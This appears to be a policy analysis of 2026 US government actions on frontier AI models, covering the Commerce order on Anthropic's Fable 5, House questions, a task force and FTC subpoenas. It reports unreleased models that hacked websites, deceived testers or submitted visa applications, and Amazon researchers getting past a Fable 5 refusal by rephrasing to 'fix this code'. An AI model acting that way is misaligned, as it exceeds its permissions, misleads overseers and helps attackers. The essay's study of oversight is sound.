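Developers sometimes hold back models voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. But competitors don't have to do the same, and they can take a cautious company's customers while it waits. Reddie warns that companies' commercial incentives do not necessarily match public objectives. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept the general point, since both have asked for a legal role for government in evaluating models.

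Developers' technical expertise also has limits. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 companies disclosed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests. The companies had complete control over those models and still failed to contain them. Even a developer that could estimate the chance of a disaster at exactly 1% would have no special knowledge of whether that risk is acceptable. That depends on how much danger strangers should bear for other people's benefit, and in a democracy those strangers have a claim to take part in the decision.

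### Laws written for other purposes

If developers should not have sole control, the question remains which official should decide. In American law, that depends largely on which statute the government uses. The Commerce Department runs most export controls, the State Department runs arms export controls, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president emergency economic powers. Reddie thinks any of these three regimes might be relevant to AI models. The R Street Institute argues that the arms rules do not fit a general-purpose service with hundreds of millions of users, because they cover weapons and related technical data sold to identifiable defence contractors.

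When several laws might apply, officials can choose the one that places the fewest requirements on them. Lutnick relied partly on a power over emerging technologies that Commerce had never used before, according to an export control expert quoted by the Miami Herald. The department did not respond to questions about its authority.

Kessler has said that the letter needed no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which examine ordinary export licence applications, therefore did not have to approve it. Requiring their approval would have made it harder for one department to act on a weak case or a grudge, though it would not have settled the legal doubts.

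### Equal treatment and Amazon's report

Three facts led people to suspect that the government had singled out Anthropic. Amazon, whose report prompted the order, invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Commerce put no similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the R Street Institute says the same technique worked on it. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's refusal to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models.

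The innocent explanation is that Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which officials believed to be unusually dangerous. Getting past Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have mattered more than getting past those of a weaker model, even if the same prompt worked on both. Amazon also had reason not to invent a problem, because as an investor and supplier it stood to lose money from a shutdown. Officials soon showed similar concern about a rival by asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

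Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, writes that officials had considered export controls even before Amazon's report, because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. Anthropic cut off the company's access, and the administration held off on the controls. This suggests that officials cared about who could use the model and were willing to forgo a restriction once Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

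The suspicious interpretation is that officials who already disliked Anthropic used a competitor's report as an excuse to punish it. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, sees a pattern of the administration increasing the pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request. The South Korean episode fits this pattern, because the pressure eased when Anthropic complied. But most regulators are harder on companies that refuse than on those that cooperate, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of a grudge.

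According to Rostoum, Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known security flaws, added code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models to review it for security problems. After Fable 5 refused, they asked the models to "fix this code". Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who called the findings routine defensive work, based that view on a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her when it asked for her assessment. She may well be right, but her review is not neutral because Anthropic chose her.

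Members of Congress were divided on the question within days. In CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, Senator Angus King, an independent, said he was "a little skeptical" because the administration had been openly hostile to Anthropic. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, thought officials were right to treat advanced cyber capabilities as a security issue, but warned against disadvantaging American companies and defenders. Senator Mike Rounds, another Republican, wanted a briefing before making a judgment.

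Several kinds of evidence would help separate the two explanations:

- Test records from before 12 June. If government testers had run Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5 and found that Fable 5 went much further, the different treatment would be easy to defend. If nobody had made the comparison, officials were careless, though not necessarily biased.
- Messages between the officials who approved the order. Discussion of the Pentagon dispute, or a role for the Pentagon officials involved in it, would support the suspicious reading.
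- Reports about other developers. If Commerce had received an equally serious report about another company's model and left that model on sale, it would need to explain why.
- Amazon's conduct. Its report would look more neutral if it had tested its own and other companies' models in the same way, and had warned Anthropic before it went to the government.

An early draft of Lutnick's letter would prove little, because officials had already considered controls over the South Korean company.

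The two explanations can both be partly true. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Officials who already distrusted the company may have sincerely believed Amazon's report and been too quick to treat Amodei's objections as defiance. That would explain the hasty order and its quick reversal better than a deliberate plan to ruin Anthropic would.

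### The House letter of 18 June

Six days after the order, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for much of this evidence. Sam Liccardo, who represents much of Silicon Valley, and Ted Lieu are Democrats, and Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin are Republicans. In their letter, they asked twelve questions and requested a response by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5 that day, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have published a reply to the letter. Kessler's testimony to a different group of House members in July comes closest to an answer. The table lists the main questions alongside officials' public statements.

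| What the four members asked | What officials have said publicly |
|---|---|
| Did Commerce follow the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies? | Kessler said the order needed no interagency review |
| What facts showed an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence? | Lutnick named the risk but gave no supporting facts |
| Who carried out the technical evaluations, and what did they find? | Kessler named CAISI but did not describe its findings |
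| Do other models have the same capability, and did Commerce judge them all by one standard? | Officials have published no comparison |
| When did officials first raise the concern, and did Anthropic get a chance to fix it? | Sacks said Anthropic refused, which the company disputes |
| What would restore access, and who decides? | Lutnick restored it without publishing his criteria |
| Will other developers receive such letters, or will Commerce make a general rule? | Kessler expected more rules on model releases but gave no timetable |

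The four members offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy does not fully explain the lack of a reply. Ending the controls on 30 June made some of their questions less urgent, but not those about equal treatment or future orders. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

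Four members of Congress cannot force a department to answer on their own, but a committee can issue a subpoena. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how agencies have handled AI. It also expects them to ask about CAISI's independence and AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project. Those donations could raise a question of equal treatment if Congress found that the government had treated donors more leniently than other developers.

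### The task force and the Federal Trade Commission

By the time those inquiries begin, members will have more offices to question. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

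According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. If the period runs from that date, the report is due on 12 February 2027. Members also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a study covering cybersecurity, biological risks and control over models. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

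*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no statutory authority. Its leaders can use powers their own agencies already hold. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes the task force as focused on using current law to make companies behave responsibly.

The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications to the government. Its leaders responded by telling all AI companies to notify the government immediately of such incidents and to correct the problem. They warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Curi calls this an industry-wide mandate, but without a statute behind it, the demand is closer to an informal request from officials who have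 other ways to punish a company that refuses.

Michael will build the system through which developers give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. His technical role fits the job, but he also wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic and is one of the company's fiercest critics in government. Anthropic would be reporting its worst failures to a system he designed, and it has good reason to doubt that he will treat every developer alike, even if he does.

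The FTC has firmer legal authority. It can investigate "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it had been looking into AI companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It can use the answers to prepare a lawsuit.

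The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices suits some capability concerns better than others. If a developer advertised strong safeguards that it knew were weak, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive. A developer that openly warned customers about a dangerous model would be harder to accuse of deception, although the commission might still argue that selling the model was unfair. Consumer protection law also offers little basis for deciding whether a foreign intelligence service should have access to a model.

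On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) writes that this seemed to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence that the scrutiny was disproportionate is mixed. OpenAI had also received a subpoena, and an FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had been told to testify. But the spokesperson named only Anthropic, and did so on the day the company was presenting its share offering to investors. The FTC could have avoided some of the suspicion by naming every company or none.

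### How overlapping powers weaken accountability

By late 2026, Commerce, CAISI, the NSA, the FTC, two White House offices and the task force all dealt with frontier models in some way. Some overlap is useful because NSA testers may find a danger that CAISI misses, and if industry or the White House captures one agency, another may still be free to pursue a concern the first would suppress. The FTC can also examine a company's promises to customers without deciding whether its model threatens national security.

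But overlap makes it hard to identify who made a decision. When House members asked Kessler about the analysis behind the June order, he pointed to another office in his department. The five senators sent their August letter, which asked who evaluates and restricts models, to six officials, including three cabinet members. If none of them considers the question theirs, each can wait for another to answer. Developers have the same difficulty, as OpenAI found when Lutnick told it that GPT-5.6 still needed approval from more agencies.

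Overlap can also discourage honest reporting. Ferguson helps lead the task force that tells developers to disclose incidents immediately, and he also heads the commission investigating two of them over incidents. A developer that finds a serious jailbreak may worry that its report will be used as evidence against it. It might then send officials a vague notice, written by lawyers, that does little to help them stop an attack. WilmerHale already advises AI companies to check that their voluntary commitments are consistent with what they tell Congress and regulators.

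To encourage reporting, American aviation lets pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI reporting system could likewise send incident reports to a body without enforcement powers and protect those who report promptly and truthfully. It would need exceptions for crimes and deliberate concealment, and the Federal Trade Commission could still use evidence from other sources to investigate a company.

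If one named official were responsible for each restriction, as for an informal request, Congress would know whom to question. But an official with a grudge could do more damage if no other department had to agree. Requiring a second signature from another department would reduce that risk and still leave Congress only two people to question.

### What the public has consented to

Americans elected new majorities in Congress in November 2026, partly because of AI. WilmerHale reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Those votes give Congress a reason to pay attention to AI, but they do little to settle whether the commerce secretary should be able to take a model offline before its developer has a hearing.

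Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) comes closer to that question. It describes an online survey of 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. The survey took place on 25 February, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to accept its terms. The table follows the pollster's summary of each answer.

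| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| Oppose using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 45% | 57% | 29% |
| Support using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 35% | 28% | 54% |

Among respondents who knew of the Pentagon dispute, 50% called penalising Anthropic government overreach that set a dangerous precedent, and 35% called it necessary for national security. But among Republicans in this group, 44% called the penalty necessary and 39% called it overreach.

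The parties disagreed sharply about emergency powers, despite the word "bipartisan" in the title. Most respondents (56%) had heard "not much" or nothing at all about the dispute. The survey covered military use and surveillance and took place more than three months before the Fable 5 order. Someone who opposed forcing a company to supply the military might still support taking a dangerous model off the market. The choice between "overreach" and "necessary" also left no option for people who thought a penalty might be justified after a fair hearing.

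Public support for slower AI would not settle who should decide or on what authority, because a single question about speed groups together people who would reject each other's solutions. A person who wants AI to slow down might favour a licensing law, emergency orders, a temporary ban on training larger models or an agreement between developers. Another might want all of those but trust no federal agency to carry them out. Someone who is happy with the pace of progress may still want the government to test whether models can help people make biological weapons.

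A more useful survey would describe a particular procedure and its drawbacks. For example, pollsters could ask half of their sample whether the commerce secretary should be able to shut down a model immediately and hear from the developer afterward. They could ask the other half the same question, but add that the shutdown would end after three days unless a judge approved it. The difference between the two results would show how much the public values an independent check.

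Morning Consult asked people whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. An independent scientific or ethics review board ranked highest, at 22%, ahead of the military and AI companies at 14% each. A quarter of respondents were not sure.
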